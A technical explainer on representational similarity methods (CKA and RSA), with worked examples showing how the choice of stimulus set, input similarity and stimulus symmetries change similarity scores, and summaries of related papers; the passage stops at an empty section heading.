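# How CKA and RSA similarity scores depend on the stimulus set

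## What CKA and RSA compute

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similarly two systems represent the same inputs. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, two layers of one network, two areas of a brain, or a network and a brain area. RSA comes from neuroscience, while CKA came into wide use through machine learning. For either method, a researcher presents both systems with the same images, sentences or sounds, called the stimulus set, and the method returns a single score. The score depends on the stimulus set as well as the systems, so the same two networks can score high on one collection of images and lower on another.

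A network layer may have 512 units, while a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan of a brain area yields perhaps a few hundred voxels, the small blocks of tissue whose activity the scanner registers. Comparing the two directly is difficult because nothing determines which unit should go with which voxel. Two networks of identical design have the same problem if their training began from different random weights, since a feature that sits in one unit of the first network may spread over forty units of the second. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to avoid having to match units. For each system, one can work out which stimuli evoke similar responses and which evoke different ones. Because both systems respond to the same stimuli, these patterns of similarity can be compared stimulus by stimulus. Van den Bosch, Golan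 and colleagues, in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), trace the idea to second-order isomorphism, the notion in psychology that relations among mental representations mirror relations among the things they represent.

### From responses to matrices

Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher shows four pictures to system A, which has two units, and to system B, which has three. The responses are these:

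| Stimulus | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| car | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| truck | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A system's representation of the stimulus set is the matrix of its responses, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, neuron or voxel. A's representation, $X$, has four rows and two columns, and B's, $Y$, has four rows and three columns. Each row is a point in a response space with one axis per column.

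The similarity matrix, also known as a Gram matrix, holds the inner product of the responses to every pair of stimuli. To get the entry for cat and dog in system A, multiply the two responses unit by unit and add: 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. In matrix notation the whole table is $XX^\top$. The dissimilarity matrix (RDM) holds a distance for every pair instead. With squared Euclidean distance, cat and dog in system A lie (2 − 2)² + (1 + 1)² = 4 apart. Both matrices have four rows and four columns for either system, whatever its number of units, and this is what makes the comparison possible. They are also symmetric, so the six distinct pairs carry everything except the diagonal:

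| Pair | Inner product, A | Inner product, B | Squared distance, A | Squared distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| cat, car | −3 | −3 | 16 | 12 |
| cat, truck | −5 | −1 | 20 | 8 |
| dog, car | −5 | −1 | 20 | 8 |
| dog, truck | −3 | −3 | 16 | 12 |
| car, truck | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

On the diagonal, the inner product of each stimulus with itself is 5 in system A and 3 in system B, and its distance from itself is 0 in both.

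Both systems group the animals together and the vehicles together, but they differ in finer detail. The cat lies closer to the car than to the truck in system A, and closer to the truck in system B. The first principal component of a system is the direction in response space along which its responses to the stimuli vary most, and each later component is the direction of most remaining variance. In both systems, the first component separates the animals from the vehicles. The variance along it is four times as large as the variance along the other component in system A, and twice as large in system B.

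### RSA step by step

After estimating a response pattern for each stimulus, the researcher chooses a distance and uses it to compute a dissimilarity matrix for each system. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) list the popular choices in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two response patterns, taken across units. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after a linear transformation of the response space that evens out the measurement noise. Correlation distance discards the overall level and strength of a response, while Euclidean distance keeps them, so the choice affects the result. Correlation distance was the classical choice, but van den Bosch and colleagues report that squared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances are now standard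 for brain data, along with cross-validated distances, which remove the upward bias that noise adds to any distance.

The researcher then correlates the upper triangles of the two dissimilarity matrices, which contain each pair of stimuli once and leave out the diagonal. With $n$ stimuli, each triangle has $n(n-1)/2$ entries. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used 24 objects as stimuli, which makes 276 pairs, and compared dissimilarity matrices from fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG) and the layers of a convolutional neural network by Spearman correlation.

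Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the distances, whereas Pearson correlation uses their sizes. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation for comparing models with brains, because an fMRI signal may reflect the underlying neural geometry nonlinearly, in which case a model can predict at most the order of the dissimilarities. When a model predicts many ties, as a model of pure categories does, they prefer Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation that doesn't unfairly favor such a model. The choice matters even with four pictures. On the squared distances in the table, Pearson correlation gives 0.72 and Spearman correlation gives 0.50. Cat–dog and car–truck are the closest pairs in both systems, and the large gap between those pairs and the rest raises the Pearson value. Ranking treats that gap like any other step, so differences in the order of the remaining four pairs have more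 effect on the Spearman value.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They drew on earlier work on kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two data points. When the kernel is the inner product, CKA is the same as two older statistics, Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951) and the RV coefficient (1976).

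CKA first centres each unit's responses by subtracting their mean over the stimulus set. This changes nothing in the example, where the columns already sum to zero, but it matters a great deal in real networks. If every unit has a positive baseline, uncentred inner products all contain the same large constant, which makes two unrelated systems look alike. Because the mean depends on the chosen stimuli, changing the stimulus set also moves the origin from which CKA measures responses.

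For centred $X$ and $Y$, linear CKA has two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The kernel form, on the left, multiplies the two similarity matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both matrices' Frobenius norms. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, with each laid out as one long vector. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA this way. The covariance form, on the right, takes the covariance of every unit in one system with every unit in the other (up to a constant that cancels), squares these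 values, and adds them.

Both methods give the same answer for the four pictures. In the covariance form, unit 1 of system A has an inner product of 8 with each of units 1 and 2 of system B, and all other pairs give zero, so the numerator is 8² + 8² = 128. Multiplying the two similarity matrices entry by entry and summing also gives 128, of which 60 comes from the diagonal. The denominator is √272 × √80, about 147.5, so CKA is 0.87. The score is high because the systems share the direction with the most variance, which counts for more than the lower-variance directions in which they differ. Linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1. With few stimuli and many units, the plain formula gives inflated values, which debiased CKA corrects.

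### The version with a local kernel

Other kernels can take the place of the inner product. For two kernel matrices $K$ and $L$, one computes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), originally a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Multiplying a kernel matrix by $H$ on both sides centres it, so every row and column sums to zero. CKA is $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$ divided by the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)$.

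The usual alternative to the linear kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. The similarity of two stimuli is 1 when their responses coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls, and with a small bandwidth only near neighbours count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 times the median distance between stimuli. At 0.4, the squared distances of 4, 16 and 20 in system A give similarities of about 0.46, 0.04 and 0.02, so the difference between 16 and 20 almost disappears. RBF CKA between the two systems is 0.96, above the linear score, because the systems differ only in the distances between pairs that this kernel treats as far apart. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear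 one by default.

### What leaves the score unchanged

Linear CKA does not change when the response space is rotated or reflected, because the inner products between stimuli stay the same. This includes reordering the units, which should not affect any sensible score. Multiplying all of a system's responses by a positive constant also leaves linear CKA unchanged, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. The same holds for RBF CKA if the bandwidth is proportional to the median distance. In RSA, rotation preserves Euclidean distances but generally changes correlation distances, because correlation distance subtracts the mean across units, and rotation can change that mean.

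CKA does change when a single direction is stretched. If unit 2 of system A responds four times as strongly and nothing else changes, CKA with system B falls from 0.87 to 0.22, and CKA between system A and its stretched copy is only 0.47. Yet the stretch need not change a network's output, since the next layer can divide its weights on that unit by four. For this reason, Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity score should ignore all invertible linear transformations, which include stretching and rotation. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that finds the best-correlated combinations of units in two systems, does ignore them.

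Kornblith and colleagues rejected that position on several grounds. They proved that if a score is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, it has the same value for any two representations with at least as many units as stimuli, provided that the responses to the stimuli are linearly independent. This is because some invertible transformation always turns one such representation into the other. The case is common, since many convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images. They also pointed out that training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions in which its input varies most, and the solution it reaches can depend on the scale of the input. Rotating the input has neither effect, at least in the linear case. Finally, they noted that networks that start from different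 random weights end up with similar large principal components, and that distances between images in a network's response space have proved useful in practice, for example in transferring the style of one picture to another. A score that doesn't depend on scale cannot distinguish a pair of networks that match in their large components from a pair that match only in their small ones.

CKA is unchanged only by rotation and uniform scaling. A score that was also invariant to the rescaling of individual units would be invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because rotations and those rescalings together generate all of them. The reasons for this choice concern how networks learn and which directions they have in common. Raghu's point about function still holds, because two networks with identical outputs can have a CKA well below 1.

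### When RSA and CKA coincide

In typical use the two methods give different numbers, and their users have tended to regard them as separate tools. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that little separates them. Any kernel matrix $K$ yields a dissimilarity matrix through

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

and for inner products this is the squared Euclidean distance (cat and dog in system A: 5 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 4). Now centre $D$ by multiplying it by $H$ on both sides. The term $K_{ii}$ is constant along each row and $K_{jj}$ along each column, so centring removes both and leaves $HDH=-2HKH$. The factor of −2 cancels when one takes the cosine between two such matrices. RSA therefore equals linear CKA exactly if the researcher uses squared Euclidean distance, centres the dissimilarity matrices in this way, and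 compares them by cosine similarity. In the example, the cosine between the raw dissimilarity matrices is 0.95, and after centring it is 0.87, the CKA value.

The result extends to other kernels. The RBF kernel corresponds to a dissimilarity of 2 − 2$k$, which rises with distance and then levels off. Williams notes that this makes RBF CKA a form of topological RSA, a recent variant that keeps small distances and flattens large ones. With unsquared Euclidean distance, the same calculation gives the square of distance correlation instead of linear CKA, which follows from the formulas in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023).

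Williams leaves partly open whether to centre. He argues for centring because raw distances are never negative, so two dissimilarity matrices always have something in common. In his example of three stimuli in two dimensions, CKA is 0, the least possible similarity, but the cosine between the uncentred matrices is about 1/3, and no arrangement of three points in the plane gives a lower cosine. Placing the stimuli at −1, 1 and 0 on a line for one system and at 1, 1 and −2 for the other reproduces this cosine of 1/3.

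Much published RSA falls outside the equivalence because it uses Spearman correlation or ordinary Pearson correlation over the upper triangle. Williams set Spearman correlation aside as hard to analyse. The Pearson version omits the diagonal and subtracts one overall mean, whereas centring subtracts row and column means. (All rows have the same mean in the four-picture example, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.87 there comes entirely from the diagonal.) On real data the variants can still agree fairly well. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared people's brain responses to scenes with one another and with vision and language models, and reports alignment for each parcel of cortex. Replacing Pearson with Spearman correlation hardly changed the values, and the two sets correlated at 0.99 across parcels. The RSA and CKA values correlated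 at 0.91. CKA gave higher alignment in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower alignment in early visual areas, which the paper attributes to the weight CKA gives to dominant components.

### Three claims that a score may serve

The most modest claim is that two systems have similar geometry on the stimuli tested. A high score supports this almost by definition, apart from measurement noise in brain recordings. "Similar" means similar up to rotation and uniform scaling, with the directions of largest variance counting most. A CKA of 0.87 between systems A and B means that they arrange these four pictures in much the same way, even though they disagree about whether a cat is more like a car or a truck.

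A researcher who shows 24 objects to a brain and a network usually wants to claim that the two systems have similar geometry on a wider population of stimuli, such as natural photographs. The score on those 24 objects is then an estimate from a sample. Van den Bosch and colleagues observe that users of RSA generally want to generalise over stimuli as well as over the people in the study. Schütt and colleagues (2023) developed statistical methods for this purpose, which resample both people and stimuli to estimate how far a conclusion depends on the particular ones in the experiment. But resampling can only draw on the stimuli in the experiment, so if all the photographs show single objects on a white background, it can't show how the systems compare on street scenes.

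Shared computation is a still stronger claim. It means that the two systems extract the same features of the input and use them to produce their outputs. Suppose that in the four pictures the animals stand on grass and the vehicles on asphalt. System A might separate them by outline and system B by the colour of the ground, without changing any number in the tables above. More pictures of the same kind would not reveal the difference, but a picture of a car on a lawn might. A direction with large variance can also dominate the score even if no later computation uses it. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that one can compare response matrices whether or not the responses represent anything in a meaningful sense, which on the usual view requires that some further computation uses them.

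Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity from functional similarity, which is agreement in what two networks output, and warn that networks can be similar in either respect but not the other. The only inference they allow is that if two networks' outputs differ markedly, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Even then, a given score may not reflect the difference in representations if it lies in something the score ignores.

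## Mathematical results: how the stimulus set enters the score

When two systems respond linearly to features of the stimuli, a short calculation shows exactly how CKA depends on the stimulus set. Real networks and brains are not linear, but even in the linear case, changing only the stimuli can produce every score from 0 to 1 for a single pair of systems.

### Linear systems and the covariance of the stimuli

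Suppose that $p$ features describe each stimulus, such as its shape, colour and texture. Let $Z$ be the matrix of feature values, with one row per stimulus, one column per feature, and each column's mean subtracted. In a linear system, each unit's response is a weighted sum of the features, so $X=ZA$ and $Y=ZB$. Here $A$ and $B$ are weight matrices, not the two systems in the four-picture example. The covariance matrix of the features over the $n$ stimuli is $S=Z^\top Z/n$.

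The covariance form of linear CKA, which *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) also uses to compare populations of neurons, requires only the products $X^\top Y$, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$. Substituting gives $X^\top Y=A^\top Z^\top ZB=nA^\top SB$, and the other two products follow the same pattern. The factors of $n$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|A^\top S B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top S A\|_F\,\|B^\top S B\|_F}$$

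Every term in the score combines the systems' weights with $S$, which the stimulus set determines. If a feature never varies across the stimuli, its row and column in $S$ are zero, so the systems' weights on it have no effect on the score. If two features always vary together, their rows in $S$ are equal, so a weight on one has the same effect on the score as a weight on the other. Dividing by the norms only corrects for the overall scale of each system's responses, so the score still depends on the stimulus set.

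Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the case in which the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. $S$ is then the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula and CKA becomes the cosine between $AA^\top$ and $BB^\top$. They derived the same limit for RSA with many stimuli, provided the researcher correlates inner products across stimulus pairs. They were studying superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units. If two such networks have $m$ units each and independent random weights on the same $p$ features, their expected score is about $m/p$ when $m$ is much smaller than $p$. For example, two networks with 50 units each that encode the same 1,000 features in this way would score about 0.05. In simulations, some pairs of networks with partly overlapping features scored higher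 than pairs with identical features, because the networks with identical features encoded them in fewer units.

When features correlate, the score is the same cosine with $A$ replaced by $S^{1/2}A$ and $B$ by $S^{1/2}B$. Changing the stimulus set thus has the same effect on the score as changing the weights of both systems at once. If two image collections give different scores, a researcher can't tell from the scores alone whether the networks process the collections differently or apply the same weights to differently correlated features.

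### An example with shape, colour and texture

Let each stimulus have a shape (say, round or square), a colour (red or green) and a texture (striped or plain), each coded as +1 or −1. System $X$ has one unit for shape and one for colour, and system $Y$ has one for shape and one for texture. Each unit responds with the value of its feature, so the features have equal strength. Otherwise, the stronger feature would dominate the score.

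Suppose that both values of each feature are equally common, that shape is independent of the other two features, and that colour and texture have correlation $r$ in the stimulus set. With the features in the order shape, colour, texture,

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&r\\0&r&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^\top SB=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&r\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^\top SA=B^\top SB=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

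The squared norm of $A^\top SB$ is $1+r^2$, and each norm in the denominator is $\sqrt2$, so CKA is $(1+r^2)/2$. On the balanced set of eight stimuli, which contains every combination once, $r$ is 0 and CKA is 0.5. If three quarters of the stimuli pair red with stripes or green with plain, $r$ is 0.5 and CKA rises to about 0.63. If all of them do, $r$ and CKA are both 1, although system $X$ still has no access to texture and system $Y$ has none to colour.

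If all the stimuli have the same shape, centring sets the shape units to zero, leaving a colour unit in one system and a texture unit in the other. CKA is then $r^2$. On a balanced set, CKA is 0, even though both systems would respond identically to a change of shape. When colour and texture coincide, CKA is 1, even though the systems share no feature that varies across the stimuli.

In intermediate cases, CKA is $(v^2+r^2)/(v^2+1)$, where $v$ is the variance of shape, which is 1 when the two shapes are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. If colour and texture are uncorrelated, CKA falls from 0.5 when the shapes are equally common to 0.11 when there are nine round objects for every square one ($v = 0.36$). When one shape dominates the collection, CKA can therefore fail to reflect most of what the systems have in common.

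RSA moves in the same direction but gives different numbers. With squared Euclidean distance, each feature that differs between two stimuli adds 4 to the distance in any system that encodes it. The balanced set has 28 pairs of distinct stimuli, which fall into seven equally large groups:

| Features that differ | Number of pairs | Squared distance, X | Squared distance, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| texture | 4 | 0 | 4 |
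| colour | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| colour, texture | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| shape | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| shape, texture | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| shape, colour | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| shape, colour, texture | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Both columns of distances have a mean of 32/7. Over the seven groups, the products of the paired deviations sum to 96/7 and the squared deviations in either column sum to 320/7, so the Pearson correlation is 96/320, or 0.30. When colour and texture always coincide, the two systems have the same distance for every pair, so the correlation is 1. If all the stimuli have the same shape, only the first three rows remain, with two pairs each. Their distances are 0 and 4, 4 and 0, and 4 and 4, which gives a correlation of −0.5.

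| Stimulus set | Linear CKA | RSA, Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Shape varies, colour and texture coincide | 1 | 1 |
| One shape, all four combinations of colour and texture | 0 | −0.50 |

As with the four pictures, the differences between the columns come entirely from the diagonal of the dissimilarity matrix, which this form of RSA leaves out. On the balanced set, including the diagonal adds an eighth row to the table of distances, with a distance of 0 in both systems, and raises the correlation to exactly 0.5. For a single shape, adding a row of zeros raises the value from −0.5 to 0.

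The negative correlation comes from the design, not from the systems representing the stimuli in opposite ways. Among four distinct stimuli with one shape, any two with the same colour must differ in texture, so a zero distance in one system always goes with a nonzero distance in the other. Repetition weakens this constraint, and with ten pictures of each combination, RSA is 0.49 for the balanced set and −0.03 for the single shape, close to the CKA values. Using Spearman instead of Pearson correlation changes only the first of the three original values, from 0.30 to 0.32.

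When colour and texture coincide, the two similarity matrices are identical, so no other kernel or distance can distinguish the systems either. As with the animals on grass, only stimuli that separate the two features would help. Confounded stimuli cause the same problem in some brain studies.

### How similarity among the inputs raises the score

A feature can also be common to two systems only because it is prominent in the input. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, argued that this inflates both CKA and RSA. Two nearly identical photographs have nearly identical pixel values, so the first few layers of almost any network respond to them in nearly the same way, while two very different photographs usually evoke different responses. The similarity matrices of two networks therefore both resemble that of the raw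 inputs, and so resemble each other, even if the networks have random weights and compute nothing useful. Cui and colleagues call the similarity structure of the inputs a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate without a direct connection between them.

The linear formula shows how large the effect can be. If a layer has many random units, $AA^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so $XX^\top=ZAA^\top Z^\top$ is close to a multiple of the input's own similarity matrix, $ZZ^\top$. For two layers with $m$ units each and independent Gaussian weights, dividing the expected numerator of CKA by the expected denominator gives

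$$\frac{m}{m+P+1},\qquad P=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}$$

Here $P$ is the participation ratio of the stimuli, an estimate of how many dimensions carry their variance. The random-weight result of Liu and colleagues is the special case in which all $p$ features vary equally and independently, so $P=p$. With 500 units, the expected score is about 0.98 when $P=10$ and about 0.09 when $P=5{,}000$. Photographs concentrate much of their pixel variance in a few broad patterns of light and dark, so their $P$ is towards the low end of this range and random layers get high similarity scores.

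Cui and colleagues illustrated the problem with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and 20 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made two scrambled networks by adding strong random noise to the weights of a trained one. In the first layer, the two scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95. But 20 images can't have a participation ratio above 19 after centring, so two random linear layers of 500 units would score at least 0.96 on any 20 images. The scrambled networks' high score therefore reflects both the similarity of the photographs and the small number used.

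### The regression fix and its results

To remove the confounder, Cui and colleagues compute a similarity matrix $K^0$ for the raw inputs and subtract from each network's similarity matrix $K$ the part that $K^0$ predicts:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle_F}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle_F}$$

The brackets denote the sum of products of corresponding entries. The correction is an ordinary linear regression, without an intercept, that treats every pair of stimuli as an observation. For RSA, they apply it to the dissimilarity matrices and then take the Spearman correlation of the residuals. For CKA, the subtraction can leave a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no kernel matrix has, so they set those eigenvalues to zero before computing the score. Rotating or uniformly scaling the responses does not change the corrected scores.

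In the illustration, the correction lowered the score of the two scrambled networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. A larger experiment compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each of eight blocks of layers, Cui and colleagues counted how many of these pairs scored above the 95% range for pairs of random networks. The correction raised the average proportion across blocks from 0.24 to 0.50 for CKA and from 0.02 to 0.25 for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, all the trained pairs scored above the range with corrected CKA and none did with ordinary CKA. Beyond the fourth block, none did with either version.

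The gain depends on how the random networks are generated. The figures above come from networks with large Gaussian weights. In the preprint, Cui and colleagues also shuffled the weights of a trained network, which preserves the overall distribution of the weights. Against this baseline, ordinary CKA already identified 41% of the trained pairs, and the correction raised the figure to 51%.

Cui and colleagues also tested the dependence on stimuli more directly. They added increasing amounts of noise to a trained network's weights, producing six versions that should be progressively less similar to the original on any images. They then computed the scores on 19 collections of CIFAR-10 images, each with a different kind of corruption, such as blur or reduced contrast, and checked how often a score placed adjacent versions in the right order with a clear margin. CKA did so in 18% of cases, and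 the correction raised this to 29%. On 20 samples of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 65% and 80%. The correction evidently leaves most of the variation across the corrupted collections in place.

The correction produced the largest improvement in language models. The researchers further trained copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages, on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentence pairs. They expected a copy to remain closer to the original if its language was closer to English, which had the most data in the original training. Across languages, the rank correlation between CKA and this expected closeness was −0.23 without the correction and 0.72 with it. Each comparison used sentences in the copy's own language, so the stimulus set changed along with the network. Cui and colleagues attribute the unexpectedly high CKA for Russian to the Russian sentences rather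 than to a small change in the model. With four languages, though, each layer's rank correlation is computed from just four points. For images in four styles, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.68 to 0.75.

Correcting CKA for input similarity hardly improved its agreement with behaviour. For 50 networks that differed only in their random initial weights, Cui and colleagues correlated representational dissimilarity with differences in accuracy on corrupted images. The average rank correlation was 0.139 with ordinary CKA and 0.145 with the corrected version. This suggests that input similarity matters most when comparisons span different kinds of data. They expect both versions to support similar conclusions when all comparisons use a single dataset.

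### What the correction may remove

The regression treats everything that resembles the input as spurious, but a system may preserve the similarities among its inputs because later processing needs them. If two systems both reproduced $K^0$ exactly, the subtraction would leave two matrices of zeros, and the score would be undefined. With measurement noise, the score would mainly reflect the noise. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that in some neuroscience applications the similarity structure of the input is a feature that one should not remove.

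With the balanced set of shapes, the correction can discard a real similarity. Suppose that distances in the input count shape, colour and texture equally. Regressing these distances out of both systems lowers the Spearman RSA score from 0.32 to −0.5, although both systems encode shape. System $X$ encodes shape and colour, so subtracting a common multiple of all three features leaves it with a negative contribution from texture. System $Y$ encodes shape and texture, so it is left with a negative contribution from colour. When colour and texture coincide, the two systems have identical matrices both before and after the subtraction. The score stays at 1, and the correction does not remove the confound between colour and texture, which matters most for deciding which feature each system uses.

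Another difficulty is the assumption that a network's similarity matrix is the sum of a multiple of $K^0$ and an unrelated remainder. In the preprint, Cui and colleagues found that adding squares and higher powers of input similarity barely improved the fit, though it helped slightly in the deepest layers. They also tried regressing out the preceding layer's similarity matrix instead of the input's. This identified more of the trained pairs in most comparisons, but it discards what the earlier layers computed, which researchers usually want to include in the comparison.

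### Stimuli with a symmetry

Input similarity can make different networks look alike. Conversely, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) prove in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that systems with the same function can have different similarity matrices. Their simplest example uses stimuli on a ring, such as directions of movement, described by an angle from 0° to 360°. Four neurons have preferred directions 90° apart. Each responds with the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or with zero if the cosine is negative. This cut-off, called rectification, is common in artificial networks.

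Nothing about the ring determines where the first preferred direction should lie. Let $\varphi$ be its offset from 0°. At an offset of 0°, each of the four directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° drives a single neuron. At 45°, each direction drives two neurons equally:

| Stimulus | Responses of the four neurons, offset 0° | Responses of the four neurons, offset 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
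| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

The inner product of neighbouring stimuli is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. It is 0 at an offset of 0°, rises to 0.5 at 45°, and returns to 0 at 90°, where the neurons have only swapped preferred directions. At every offset, opposite stimuli have an inner product of 0 and each stimulus has an inner product of 1 with itself. The CKA between the codes at 0° and 45° is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, the lowest value for any two offsets with these four stimuli. A linear readout can still recover the stimulus perfectly at any offset if its weights rotate with the preferred directions.

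Rectification causes the change. Without it, the four responses would be a linear function of the stimulus, and the inner product of the responses to two stimuli would be twice the cosine of the angle between the stimuli at every offset. When the responses are rectified, rotating the preferred directions changes which neurons are silent for a given stimulus, and no rotation of the response space can undo that.

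Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth derive the exact condition under which the similarity matrix stays the same. Let $h(x)$ be the response to stimulus $x$, and let $g$ be a symmetry of the stimuli, such as a rotation of the ring. Applying the symmetry to the code gives a new response, $h(g^{-1}x)$. The inner products between all pairs of stimuli remain unchanged if and only if there is an orthogonal matrix $O(g)$, which stands for a rotation or reflection of the response space, such that

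$$h(g^{-1}x)=O(g)\,h(x)\quad\text{for every stimulus }x$$

The matrix may depend on the symmetry but not on the stimulus. The condition is sufficient because orthogonal matrices preserve inner products. It is necessary because two sets of vectors with the same inner products always differ by an orthogonal transformation.

This condition covers every possible stimulus, but an experiment uses a finite set. Two directions that activate the same neurons at both offsets have the same inner product before and after the shift, so an experiment with only such pairs would not reveal the difference. The result also depends on the similarity measure. In the example, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 between opposite stimuli and $2-2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$ between neighbouring stimuli. For any two offsets strictly between 0° and 90°, each dissimilarity matrix therefore contains only two distinct values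 in the same arrangement, and the RSA correlation is exactly 1. At an offset of 0° all the distances are equal, and the correlation is undefined. CKA does change with the offset, and RSA would too if the set also included the directions halfway between the four.

The claim that the codes have the same function applies only to tasks with rotational symmetry. A stimulus and its rotated version must be equally common, and rotating a stimulus must either leave the correct answer unchanged or rotate it correspondingly. The measure of error must also treat all directions alike. Under these assumptions, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a shifted code supports exactly the same performance, including under common models of neural noise. If rotation leaves the correct answer unchanged, the readout can also stay the same. But if the vertical and horizontal directions have special significance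 in the task, the offset may affect performance.

More neurons make the effect smaller. For $N$ neurons, where $N$ is a multiple of four and each neuron still responds to half the ring, the inner product of neighbouring stimuli varies by $(2/N)\tan(\pi/N)$ relative to the diagonal. This is 0.5 for four neurons, about 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. Narrower tuning increases the variation. Training can also undo the benefit of having more neurons. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually aligned along four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

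To test the result on images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct a handwritten Japanese character in 180 orientations. Among networks with 15 active neurons, reconstruction quality had no clear relation to the offset ($r=0.03$). CKA between pairs of networks fell as their offsets moved apart ($r=-0.91$), although the correlation was weaker when the responses weren't normalised ($r=-0.56$). The similarity matrices of three standard vision models also changed with image rotation. This result shows only that the dependence can occur in those models, because object recognition doesn't necessarily treat all orientations alike.

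The correction by Cui and colleagues does not in general remove this effect. If the input similarities respect the symmetry, the regression subtracts the same matrix at every offset, so the difference between two codes remains. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) likewise finds that raw RSA and CKA scores depend on factors irrelevant to the task, but argues that a suitable correction can recover a core geometry that the task determines.

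Whether to correct for the offset depends on the research question. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call the dependence a confound in the statistical sense and say that it may be "either a bug or a feature". A neuroscientist who wants to know whether each direction activates one cell or a mixture of cells needs a score that separates the codes at 0° and 45°. But the drop in CKA between these codes would mislead someone asking whether two animals can distinguish the same directions.

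## The same networks compared on many datasets

In the linear example, changing the mix of shapes, colours and textures moved CKA from 0 to 1 while both systems stayed the same. Photographs don't combine these features so neatly, so the example doesn't show how much scores change in practice. Several groups have examined this by computing the scores for the same trained networks on different datasets.

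### Consistency across datasets

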